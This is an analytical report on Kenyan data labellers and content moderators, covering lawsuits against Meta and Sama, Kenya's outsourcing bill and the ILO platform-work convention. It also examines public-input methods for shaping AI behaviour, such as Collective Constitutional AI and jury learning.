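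The chain is longer when a developer orders human labour through a cloud service. Amazon lets its cloud customers add human reviewers to their software, either from more than 500,000 contractors on Mechanical Turk or from recommended suppliers. Amazon checks those suppliers' security and whether their employees sign non-disclosure agreements, but Silva found no sign that it checks the employees' working conditions. Google and Microsoft offer similar services. A worker who disagrees with a rule may have to reach the customer through a supplier and a marketplace that have no reason to pass the message on, and the customer may not know who is doing the work.

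Some developers are also buying stakes in their suppliers. Meta announced in June 2025 that it would buy 49 per cent of Scale AI, which in Silva's view makes it harder for Meta to claim that suppliers are somebody else's responsibility. Google, which reportedly accounted for about a fifth of Scale's revenue, quickly cut ties to keep its plans from a rival. A month later Scale announced cuts affecting 200 employees and 500 subcontractors. Scale told SOMO that it remains independent and that nothing links Meta's investment to its contributors' earnings or opportunities. That may be true of how Meta acts as an owner, but the investment led Google to leave, which took work away.

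Workers who speak up have sometimes been punished for it. Silva cites press reports that GlobalLogic fired people working on Google's AI after they raised concerns about pay and conditions. Silva also cites a Brazilian investigation of a platform that made workers give up their right to sue as a group. Staff at Covalen in Dublin, who do AI training and other work for Meta, went on strike in January 2026, partly to win recognition for their union. Fairwork had scored four of the suppliers on SOMO's list and found that only one protected workers' freedom to organise.

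Google has guidelines for buying data work ethically, and Microsoft commissioned or conducted an assessment of its AI supply chain that identified low wages, unpaid labour and unsafe conditions as risks. Silva accepts that these measures may help, but argues that outsiders can't tell whether they do as long as developers keep their suppliers secret. The report calls on developers to name their suppliers and to give workers a clear way to report abuses and obtain a remedy.

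### The workers' organisations

In May 2023 about 150 people who had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT met in Nairobi and voted to form the African Content Moderators Union. They came from several suppliers, which made the union less vulnerable to the sudden loss of any one contract. A union confined to Sama's Meta project would have lost most of its members in April 2026.

Some former Facebook moderators allege that they lost their jobs at Sama after trying to form a union, and that another supplier then refused to hire them. Kenyan courts are now considering, among other questions, whether the companies are liable.

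Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* that a Kenyan court granted outsourced workers the right to join unions and to benefit from collective agreements at their workplace. COTU, Kenya's national union federation, welcomed the ruling. Its value to data workers depends on which employer their union bargains with. In a factory, contract staff may be able to share in the owner's agreement with its own employees. But Sama's staff worked in Sama's offices, so a union there would ordinarily bargain with Sama, which could not promise that Meta would keep the contract or change a labelling rule.

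Members of the Data Labelers Association do the kind of work this report mainly covers. Its president, Joan Kinyua, has focused on pay and protection from harm. She told Arends that if she worked directly for Meta, "I'm going to be paid well." She said that large technology companies obey labour law in countries that take it seriously, but that in Kenya "there's nothing to follow". Its vice-president, Ephantus Kanyugi, has complained about platforms that closed accounts just before payday. Both want the law and the companies to treat data labelling as a proper job.

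Kings Korodi, who co-founded another Nairobi group, Techworker Community Africa, objected to the "productivity metrics, accuracy scores, and automated task allocation" that determine how fast people work and whether they keep their jobs. This complaint relates more directly to the labels themselves, because a worker who disputes an accuracy score may be saying that the reference answer is wrong. A fair procedure for such disputes would sometimes correct the client's data as well as the worker's record.

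### The lawsuits against Meta and Sama

The main Kenyan cases concern people who moderated Facebook posts, an older kind of outsourced work than data labelling. They matter to data labellers because the two jobs share an employer and an office, and both raise the question of whether a client can be legally liable for how its supplier treats workers.

Daniel Motaung, a former moderator from South Africa, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022, alleging poor working conditions, too little mental health support and retaliation for trying to organise. Business Day's *Inside Kenya's hidden deals with Big Tech* (2026) reports that another 43 moderators brought a case in March 2023, arguing that Meta was responsible because it benefited from their work and controlled parts of it. Meta replied that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over a foreign company. On 20 September 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected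 that argument, which allowed the claims to proceed.

The second case seems to have grown considerably. Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* describes it as a claim against Meta, Sama and Majorel, a supplier that later became involved in Facebook's moderation. The case was before the labour court in Nairobi on 19 October 2026. The moderators accuse the companies of human trafficking, forced labour, unlawful dismissal, union-busting and deliberately harming their mental health. The trafficking claim depends partly on how people were recruited and whether they knew what the job involved before accepting it. No court has yet found that any of this happened.

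Muthoni reports at least one more claim in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. The 3.6 billion shillings works out at 120 million for each claimant. One of them says that Sama and Meta dismissed anyone who failed "to toe the line". HapaKenya puts the total that moderators are seeking in the longer-running cases at more than $1.6 billion.

Unlike every complaints channel described so far, these lawsuits require the defendant to respond. But they are slow, and more than four years after Motaung sued, the courts had decided where the moderators could bring their claims but not whether the claims were true.

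On 9 November, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama, one of the defendants, was winding down and selling its assets, according to a letter to its creditors. The company blamed the lawsuits, but losing the Meta contract in April probably hurt it too. If the moderators win, Sama may have little left to pay them with, so it will matter a great deal whether Meta is also liable.

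### Kenya's bill on outsourced workers

Kenya's parliament has been working on rules about who is responsible for people who work for outsourcing firms. The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, which included such rules, was published on 11 November 2024, less than two months after Meta lost in the Court of Appeal. On 9 December, President William Ruto said publicly that Sama had brought its court cases to him. He said "we have changed the law" and promised that nobody would sue the company again.

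He had spoken too soon, because the bill was still before parliament. Business groups, including the Kenya Association of Manufacturers, wanted responsibility to stay mainly with the outsourcing firm. Technology workers wanted it to extend to any company that controls their work or benefits from it. Kipruto reports in *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* that gig workers asked for changes to three clauses they thought favoured foreign investors. Some workers also went to court to stop the bill, but in June 2026 the High Court declined to intervene.

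The business groups' argument is reasonable, because a client may buy services from dozens of suppliers and can't supervise every manager at each one. When a rule makes one company responsible, an injured worker also knows whom to sue. But the argument is much less convincing when the client's own software measures the worker's breaks, as Grace said Meta's did.

The National Assembly passed the amendments on 19 August 2026. According to Internazionale's *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (2026), outsourcing firms must answer workers' claims even when another company benefits from the work, which in effect frees the client from those claims. This is nearly the opposite of what Ruto had promised Sama, since it would protect Meta and leave the supplier exposed to lawsuits. If the rule had applied to the moderators from the beginning, they would now be claiming against only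 one company, which is in liquidation. The rule may not affect cases that began years earlier, because courts are often reluctant to apply a new law to old events.

The bill was still waiting for Ruto's signature on 25 September, and it is not among the six bills that allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) lists him as signing on 26 November. It may still have become law, because under Kenya's constitution a bill does so if the president neither signs it nor sends it back within 14 days of receiving it.

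James Oyange, a former moderator, thought the message was clear whatever the bill's final text. "We are on our own," he told Business Day. The newspaper found at least 12 meetings, agreements and partnerships between the Kenyan government and large technology companies since 2023, many of which the public could not inspect. These show that the companies had ways of reaching the government that the workers lacked, though they do not prove that any company wrote the bill.

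### The ILO convention on platform work

The workers had more success in Geneva. On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Conference, where governments, employers and unions negotiate the ILO's standards, adopted Convention No. 193 on decent work in the platform economy. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. The convention covers online tasks such as data labelling as well as driving and delivery. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) calls it the first global treaty to set binding standards for gig work.

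Much of the convention, including the rights to organise, bargain collectively and have a safe workplace, applies whether or not a worker counts as an employee. Governments must make sure that platforms classify workers correctly, based mainly on how they work and are paid. But Mondaq's *ILO Adopts Global Standard On Platform Work* notes that the convention does not presume that platform workers are employees, although some had expected it to.

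Two of its provisions address problems that Remotasks workers described:

- On automated management, platforms must disclose when software makes decisions about workers and must provide a way for a person to review them, according to National Law Review's *ILO Adopts First Global Labor Standard for Platform Work* (2026).
- On account closure, the ILO's own summary, which Mondaq quotes, lists "employment termination or deactivation" among the protections that do not depend on employment status.

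A Kenyan whose account disappeared just before payday could use both. The review would have to establish whether that person had broken a rule, but not whether the rule was sensible. A rejection by a human reviewer might not count as an automated decision.

Accounts of the convention's pay rules differ. The National Law Review lists the minimum wage among the protections for all platform workers, while Human Rights Watch says governments must guarantee it to employees but need only consider it for everyone else. Human Rights Watch's account looks more reliable, because the ILO says in its summary that the convention only "encourages" governments to extend adequate pay to workers who are not employees. The difference could decide whether the convention raises pay for piece-rate workers at Remotasks, whom Scale calls independent contractors.

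It is also uncertain how far the convention covers firms like Sama. It defines platforms to include companies that organise paid work at a customer's request, online or in a particular place. That sounds broad enough to include an outsourcing firm, but Sama's staff were employees in an office, and national law may treat such firms differently. According to Mondaq, governments may also exclude some groups after consultation.

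The convention is not in force anywhere. Benin Web TV's *Digital economy* reports that at least two countries must ratify it first, and that they then have a year to adapt their laws. The earliest it could take effect is therefore June 2027, a year after the vote. It will bind only the countries that ratify it. The US and New Zealand voted against it, and Britain and India abstained, so it may not apply to many of the companies that buy data work and many of the people who do it.

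The ILO can't enforce the convention directly. The Nation Thailand's *ILO adopts first global labour standard for gig workers, riders* explains that other member states can file complaints, and workers may be able to sue a platform once their country writes the convention into its own law. Employers welcomed the discretion that countries keep. Roberto Suarez Santos, who heads their international organisation, said each country could still use its own criteria to decide who is an employee.

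### Whether stricter rules would drive clients away

Korodi told Arends that the Kenyan government neglects labour protection because it wants to attract outsourcing investment. Officials celebrated when ADEC Innovations, a Philippine-based firm, pledged $10 million and 2,000 jobs. Such jobs can be worth a lot to the people who get them, as the randomised trial at Sama found and Kamau's history suggests. If new rights lead clients to order their labels from another country, the workers who gained those rights may lose their jobs.

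Data workers who push for better conditions risk losing their work. Silva says that developers can move data work across borders quickly, which puts pressure on governments to weaken their laws. Google's contract with Appen ended a year after workers on it won a pay rise. Sama said it was liquidating because of lawsuits, so the case Kenyan workers know best can be used as a warning against going to court.

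Kenya's weak protections for workers did not stop Meta from leaving Sama, or Scale from closing Remotasks in Kenya in 2024. These departures show that a government can give up a good deal of protection without getting secure jobs in return. We can't tell from them what would have happened under stronger laws, which might have driven the companies out sooner or kept them from coming.

The cost of a stricter rule also varies greatly with what it requires. If all 1,108 people whom Sama dismissed had earned what Kamau did, their wages would have come to about $3.5 million a year, and a 50 per cent pay rise would have added $1.75 million. Meta's bill must have been higher than the wages alone, because Sama had other costs to cover, but it is hard to believe that such a sum would decide where a company of Meta's size buys its labels. The moderators are claiming $1.6 billion, more than 400 times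 the annual wage bill. Courts rarely award everything claimants ask for, but a cautious client might well leave a country to avoid liability on that scale, even if it would not leave over wages.

A rule that applies in many countries would reduce the advantage of moving work between them. This is the best argument for the ILO convention, although it applies only in countries that ratify it, so a client could still turn to India if India stays out. Another solution is to make clients check working conditions at every supplier, so that they gain less by moving work from Nairobi to Manila. Silva suggests that the European Union's law on corporate due diligence could do this, even though governments have recently weakened it.

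The objection that clients would leave the country barely applies to rules that would cost them little. For example, answering labellers' questions within a few days, or telling them why a reviewer rejected their work, would take some staff time but would often improve the data.

### A say over the job and a say over the system

Before the Geneva vote, seven African labour organisations, including the Data Labelers Association and the Kenya Union of Gig Workers, presented 11 demands. The union's chairperson, Frida Mwangi, complained of "unachievable output quotas" and "opaque rating systems". HapaKenya's *Kenyan gig workers demand Global protections at Geneva ILO Summit* lists six of the demands. None of the six is a demand for influence over labelling guidelines or how an AI model behaves, though some come closer than others.

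| Demand | Closest connection to an AI system |
|---|---|
| Full labour protection, with recognition as employees | None |
| Safeguards against opaque automated management and unjustified account closures | Covers software that manages workers, not the models they help to train |
| Full pay for all hours worked, payment of expenses and no sign-up fees | Would pay for time spent reading guidelines, whatever they contain |
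| Limits on working hours, without penalties from the platform | Rested workers might give more careful answers |
| Protection of personal data, with extra pay if companies use it to train AI | Covers the use of workers' own data in training |
| Settlement of disputes in the country where people work | Could give a worker somewhere to contest a rejected label |

The remaining five demands may cover other subjects, so the omission doesn't prove that the coalition had no interest in models. But it makes sense, because the coalition also included organisations of home workers and women who drive for a living. Drivers and raters can both lose an account overnight, but only raters have a reason to care how a chatbot answers a question about fever. Unpaid workers are also likely to ask for their pay before asking to discuss the guidelines.

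The workers' demands are for a say over their jobs, meaning influence over pay, hours, safety, monitoring and dismissal. A say over the system would mean influence over what labels mean, which answers count as good, or what the finished product may do. Someone could have a lot of one and none of the other. For example, a rater with a permanent contract and a strong union might still have to apply a rule that no one will discuss, and an unpaid volunteer on a public panel might help write that rule.

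Rights at work can make it safer to speak about the system, however. Labellers are more likely to ask an awkward question if they can't lose a contract for it, and they could use the right to bargain collectively for more than wages. A union might ask for an "unclear" option on every form, a minimum time for each passage, or a promise to answer questions about the rules within a week. Sama could have granted the minimum time only if its contract with the client allowed it, and would have needed the client's agreement for the other two. A union that wanted these changes would therefore have to bring the client into the negotiations, which outsourcing makes difficult.

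Data workers have a weaker legal claim to influence the system itself. Another Kenyan case against Meta illustrates the difference. Two Ethiopians, Abrham Meareg and Fisseha Tekle, are suing together with a Kenyan institute over Facebook's algorithms, which they say amplified hatred during the war in Tigray. Meareg's father, a chemistry professor, was shot dead outside his home in 2021 after Facebook posts attacked him. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) reported that the case was due back in court on 12 November 2026. The two men have never needed to show that they worked for Meta, because they base their claim on what they say its system did to people like them.

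Another reason to listen to Sama's employees about the glasses was that they had seen what the cameras captured, even though they were not the wearers or, as far as anyone knows, the people in the recordings. This made them useful witnesses for journalists and perhaps for the data protection commissioner, but they had no right to decide what Meta should record, and nobody had asked for their views on it.

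## Projects that give participants more say over how a model behaves

Nobody asked Sama's employees what Meta's glasses should record, but a few developers and researchers have tried to include more people's views in such decisions. Collective Constitutional AI, the only project described here that lets participants propose rules, has members of the public suggest and vote on the principles used to train a chatbot. Jury learning records who gave each label, so that a developer can choose whose labels count. In two studies from 2026, researchers asked paid workers to draw on their own lives when judging a text.

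### A constitution written by the public

In 2023 Anthropic tried out Constitutional AI with a list of principles that its own staff had not written. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a San Francisco organisation that looks for ways to give society influence over AI. The organisation's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* says that public input is crucial because generative AI will shape how people work and communicate on a mass scale.

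For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 US adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They could not check the match for race because the survey company's tools did not allow it. They also left out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with friends, after a pilot without this filter produced poor data.

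Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) records that participants were invited to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" They used Polis, an online platform for collecting opinions, to read short statements and mark each one "agree", "disagree" or "pass". After 30 votes they could add their own statements. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each.

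This was better than the playground surveys Arnstein criticised, because anyone who proposed a rule had already read roughly 30 others. But participants saw no examples of how a chatbot might behave under a rule, which Huang and colleagues later listed as something they could have done better.

The researchers reduced the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant. For instance, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. That was sensible if the only question was how to train this model. But the person who proposed the statement may have wanted Anthropic to build a reporting function, and participants had no power to decide that through this exercise.

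To choose among the 275, the researchers used Polis to sort participants into two groups whose members tended to vote alike. They gave each statement a score:

Consensus score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

The lowest score that got a statement into the constitution was about 0.72. Suppose everyone in the larger group agreed with a statement but only 40 per cent of the smaller group did. Nearly 80 per cent of all participants would support it, but its score would be 0.40 and it would be left out.

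*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a paper that compares AI training with legal reasoning, nevertheless describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". This is partly right, because although the score stops one of the two groups from outvoting the other, it does little for a small minority spread across both. If one participant in ten were disabled and all of them rejected a statement that everyone else liked, each group would still show about 90 per cent agreement, and the statement would pass easily with a score of about 0.81.

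The researchers accepted the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. They merged similar statements and turned them into instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They acknowledged that choices like these gave them some influence over the result.

### What the public's principles changed

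Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. About half of the ideas appeared in both constitutions. The public's constitution put more emphasis on impartiality, clear answers and the needs of disabled people. It also described good behaviour more often than it prohibited bad behaviour.

| Test | Model with the public's principles | Model with Anthropic's principles |
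|---|---|---|
| Language understanding, questions answered correctly | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics, questions answered correctly | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness score from raters' comparisons | 6 | 8 |
| Harm score from raters' comparisons | 0 | 22 |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

The public's principles did not make the model noticeably less capable, and the small difference in helpfulness could easily be due to chance. The 22-point gap in harm scores was only just statistically significant, and means that raters would favour one model in about 53 per cent of comparisons. It is unclear which model was less harmful, because Huang and colleagues call the score "harmfulness" in their table and "harmlessness" in their text.

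The bias test gives a clearer result. It presents a model with an ambiguous situation and checks whether the model relies on a stereotype to interpret it. Disability was among the areas with the largest improvements, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the public's principle about accessibility may be the reason. They trained only one model for each constitution, so some of the difference could still come from chance in training.

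The models also behaved differently on some contentious questions. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public's principles explained at length why scientists consider it real, and the other model refused to answer. The researchers wrote such questions to bring out differences, so the examples do not show how often the models would differ in ordinary use.

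Nobody measured how closely the model followed any particular principle. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on writing constitutions for AI, still described this as not yet investigated. Participants who found their own rule in the published list therefore could not tell whether the chatbot followed it.

They also had no say in how the model resolved conflicts between rules. The public asked for answers that are clear and concise, and that avoid information the model isn't confident about. A parent with a feverish child might get a short answer under one rule and an answer with more caveats under the other. Huang and colleagues left such choices to the model, and wrote that people would need to give these choices much more attention in practice.

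The project also used paid raters in their usual role. Both models had learned to be helpful from the same earlier set of human ratings. To test the finished models, Huang and colleagues recruited US raters through Surge AI and paid them at least California's minimum wage, then $15.50 an hour. These raters chose between answers but had no part as raters in writing the principles.

The public had real influence within the experiment, because the researchers trained a model on the principles people had chosen. Anthropic still decided what would happen to that model. Huang and colleagues did not promise to use the public's principles in a product or to hold another vote. Anthropic described the work as "very preliminary" and hoped that others would build on it. These accounts date from 2023 and 2024 and do not show how much Anthropic has used public input in later models.

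### Jury learning and the power to choose the jury

When labellers disagree about whether a comment is abusive, developers often keep only the majority's answer. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to keep the minority's answers available. They used 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The 17,280 raters also reported details such as their gender, race and political affiliation. When the researchers reduced the ratings to toxic or not toxic, raters disagreed with one another 35.9 per cent of the time.

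Gordon and colleagues trained a model to predict how each of these people would rate a new comment. A developer then chooses the makeup of a jury, usually of twelve people, such as six women and six men, or a jury with some seats reserved for Black raters when a comment is about race. The system draws many juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury and reports the median of these averages.

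Suppose the site removes any comment rated above 1, and the system predicts that the women would rate a comment 1.4 on average and the men 0.7. A jury of four women and eight men gives the comment 0.93, so it stays up. A jury of six women and six men gives it 1.05, so it comes down. The developer has changed the outcome by giving two of the men's seats to women, without changing any labels.

The predictions were more accurate than those of an ordinary classifier, which gives one answer for everybody. On the scale from 0 to 4, the average error for an individual rater fell from 0.90 to 0.61, and for Black raters from 1.12 to 0.65. A version that used the raters' groups but not their individual identities had an average error of 0.81, so much of the improvement came from treating members of a group as individuals.

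The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries and analysed the choices of 16. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members in the original pool of raters, and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members, who were very rare in that pool. These juries changed the verdict on 14 per cent of comments.

The jurors' earlier feedback counts for more than it would under a majority vote, but they still have no say. They gave their ratings once, and the system predicts what they would say about everything else. The method gives them no way to learn that they are on a jury or to correct a prediction. They also can't persuade one another, as real jurors can.

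Whoever composes the jury has the power. Gordon and colleagues openly assign that responsibility to the developer and argue that an explicit choice is better than an unexamined majority. They have a good case, because an ordinary classifier also favours some people's views, and its developer may not know whose. Their software can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. This helps an honest developer see how much depends on the jury's composition, but a dishonest one could use it to find a jury that agrees with the company.

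Coyne considers jury learning an example of authority, but it is a loose one, because the developer has not agreed to follow the jury and can change the jurors after seeing the result. Gordon and colleagues imagine a news-sharing site whose founder brings in community members to agree on the jury. That would give the members a say, provided the founder could not later overrule them.

### Paid workers who draw on their own experience

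Raters usually have little reason to explain how their lives affect their answers, and guidelines may discourage it. Researchers at Delft University of Technology have proposed "reflexive annotating", in which workers explain which parts of their background shaped a judgement. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) tested it with 30 people recruited through Prolific. They paid £9 an hour, or about £4.80 for the average 32-minute session, and later interviewed five of the workers.

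Each worker first described their ethnicity, gender and ability, and how these had affected their life. They then rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretary job and one for skincare. They highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, linked these to the parts of their identity that mattered, and explained why.

The explanations contained information that a rating alone would have lost. Two women read the skincare advertisement's promise of "flawless fairness". One said it made her feel good because she was unhappy with her skin, while the other took it to mean that she wasn't pretty enough for society. Another worker rated the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that its demand for native English speakers could exclude people who spoke the language perfectly well.

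Some workers found the task uncomfortable. One man became emotional when he remembered his childhood, and a white woman felt guilty about her advantages. Another woman hesitated to share personal details until she was assured that Prolific would not pass on her data. Others wrote very little, including one worker whose whole explanation was the word "Women".

Arzberger and colleagues call this "strategic withdrawal" and interpret it as a choice to put in no more effort, not as a misunderstanding. That is plausible, since workers had good reasons to keep their lives private. But a one-word answer could also come from haste or confusion, and five interviews aren't enough to establish which explanation applies to the other workers.

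The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much the method changed people's ratings. *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) later reported a controlled test of a related idea. The researchers recruited 104 people in Canada and the United States through Prolific and paid them 15 to 20 Canadian dollars an hour. Each person judged the harmfulness of ten invented social media posts about immigration, religion or gender. The researchers had designed the posts so that people with different experiences would probably read them differently.

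Before they saw the posts, 60 of the workers read a short story about a public dispute, such as a town meeting over housing for migrants. An AI interviewer then asked them up to five questions about their connection to the subject. It turned their answers into a first-person account, which they could review and consult while they worked. The other 44 went straight to the posts.

| Result | With the interview | Without it |
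|---|---|---|
| Average harm rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.12 | 2.78 |
| Posts rated "clearly harmful" | 17.3% | 9.5% |
| Agreement between workers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Explanations that drew on the worker's own position or knowledge | 50.8% | 20.8% |
| Median time for the session | 51 minutes | 44 minutes |

The last figures on explanations come from a smaller sample of 24 workers. Agreement was close to chance in both groups because the researchers had deliberately chosen divisive posts. They see the further fall in agreement as a success because they wanted to record more of the ways people read a post, though a company that wants everyone to apply the same policy would see it as a failure.

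The interview may have done more than bring out what workers already thought. Workers could have inferred from it that the researchers expected them to find harm, or the AI system could have changed the meaning of their experiences when it wrote them up. Munir and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, but argue that the wider spread of answers counts against simple pressure to agree. That seems right, although the spread does not rule out a general push towards harsher ratings.

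Several workers disclosed discrimination, religious hostility or an insecure immigration status. Munir and colleagues say that the interviewer did not press people who gave short answers on sensitive subjects, and that they limited its questions for the workers' sake. But the interviewer was also generally instructed to ask for a concrete memory whenever an answer was under 12 words, and workers had to write at least 50 words explaining each rating. These requirements would have made it harder for the worker who wrote "Women" to hold back.

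Someone who needed the next task would find it even harder to hold back. Workers in both studies were paid for the time they spent reflecting, but a labelling platform could easily treat an interview as unpaid training. Munir and colleagues suggest that a platform could conduct the interview once and reuse the worker's account for later tasks, and that developers could use such accounts in their models. The worker would then have supplied data that is much more personal, without necessarily gaining any control over it.

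Workers could not change the question in either study. Arzberger and colleagues gave them a definition of fairness, and Munir and colleagues gave them a scale of harm. Workers decided which of their reasons to record, but no developer had promised to act on those reasons.

### When raters should extend, inform or decide

Whether raters should draw on their own experience depends on the question. Coyne recommends that developers first ask what would make an answer right. If the answer depends on facts that are true regardless of what anyone believes, raters should supply evidence, unless the designers know the subject better. If it depends on what a community thinks, raters should supply evidence about that community. If reasonable people keep disagreeing and no outside standard settles the question, the developer must choose between extension and authority.

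The company owns its chatbot and is clearly responsible for harm, and both facts favour extension. Coyne weighs them against the risk of giving a small and arbitrary group of designers power over decisions that affect many people. The case for authority is stronger when a decision affects the public more.

The table below applies these criteria to four questions a chatbot's developer might face.

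| Question | What could settle it | Role for raters |
|---|---|---|
| Is this dose of fever medicine safe for a two-year-old? | Medical facts | Evidence, from people who know the subject |
| Would people in Spain find this joke offensive? | The views of people in Spain | Evidence, from a representative sample of them |
| Should the chatbot sound formal or excited? | No outside standard, and mainly the company's concern | Extension |
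| Should the chatbot write a cruel message to a user's former friend? | No agreed standard, and other people bear the consequences | Authority, or extension if the company openly takes responsibility |

The criteria do not always give a single answer. Who won the 2020 US election is a matter of fact, but Coyne would still let a representative panel decide whether a chatbot should answer the question, because refusing to answer has political effects. Values can also conflict, as when a truthful answer is likely to offend. Coyne proposes that developers decide how to weigh them by asking again whether the answer should come from the designers, from evidence or from a body with authority.

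This is useful advice, but it leaves the developer to sort the questions. A company that wants to keep control of a question can call it a matter of style. Few people would object if the question were about exclamation marks, but more might if it were about how a chatbot discusses immigration. Someone outside the company would need the right to dispute the classification.

### Whether hired workers can speak for anyone

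Suppose OpenAI had treated the cruel message as a question for authority and let its forty or so InstructGPT raters vote on it. A user could fairly question how the raters were chosen, since OpenAI picked them partly because they agreed with its researchers. The vote would have replaced the judgement of one small, unelected group with that of another.

The objection that participants have no mandate to speak for others applies to most data workers, however well a company treats them. For example, a labeller in Nairobi has no mandate to speak for Kenyans, let alone for chatbot users in Texas.

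A panel set up by a developer may also lack independence. Coyne answers a similar worry by noting that governments create agencies and then let them make their own decisions, so a developer could do the same with a panel. But an agency can hardly be independent if the government can dismiss its members for a decision it dislikes. Remotasks workers could lose their accounts without explanation, so a vote among them might mainly show what they thought the client wanted.

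Panels of the public are not perfectly representative either. The one that wrote principles for Anthropic included only US adults who already knew something about generative AI, and Huang and colleagues acknowledged that it could not speak for everyone the technology affects. These limits are a reason to recruit better panels, but they do not make a workforce a representative panel.

The objection is therefore a sound reason not to let existing data workers make the final decision on how a chatbot treats the public. It is a much weaker reason to deny them a voice, because they have two claims to be heard that do not depend on representing anyone.

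Data workers know where the rules fail. The Sama labeller who asked about the rape scene saw a gap in the rule, and the labellers in Buenos Aires noticed that their list of vehicles had no place for a pick-up truck. They did not need to be typical of the public to notice these gaps, and a single worker can be right about one that everyone else has missed. Coyne similarly argues that sometimes only people in the right position can anticipate a harm, so a varied group of raters may be more useful than a proportional sample.

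The AI interviews provide some support for this. Munir and colleagues had screened workers for experience of one subject, such as immigration. Workers who lacked that experience often drew on a part of their lives that the screening had not covered. An employer can't always know in advance which workers have something relevant to say.

Labellers see what is hard to label, but not necessarily what is hard for users. Labellers paid per item may also prefer a simple rule to an accurate one. A developer can take account of that when weighing an objection, but it would still learn more from answering the objection than from discouraging it. The claim supports a right to a reply, but not a right to have the objection accepted.

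The other claim comes from how the work affects the people who do it. Someone who reads descriptions of child abuse all day has an interest in how many passages they must read, what help they get and whether they can stop. That interest would be just as strong if a perfectly representative panel had written the guidelines. Workers can choose representatives to press that interest, as the Kenyan associations have tried to do, and those representatives need a mandate only from the workers.

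Decisions about what a model should allow sometimes overlap with decisions about labellers' working conditions. A public panel might vote for a filter that distinguishes serious fiction about sexual violence from material that celebrates it. Labellers would then have to read thousands of these stories, and would soon find one that the panel's rule did not cover. The panel would be better suited than the labellers to decide what the public's chatbot should allow, but it would need them to bring it the difficult story. It should not decide without them how many more stories they read that day.
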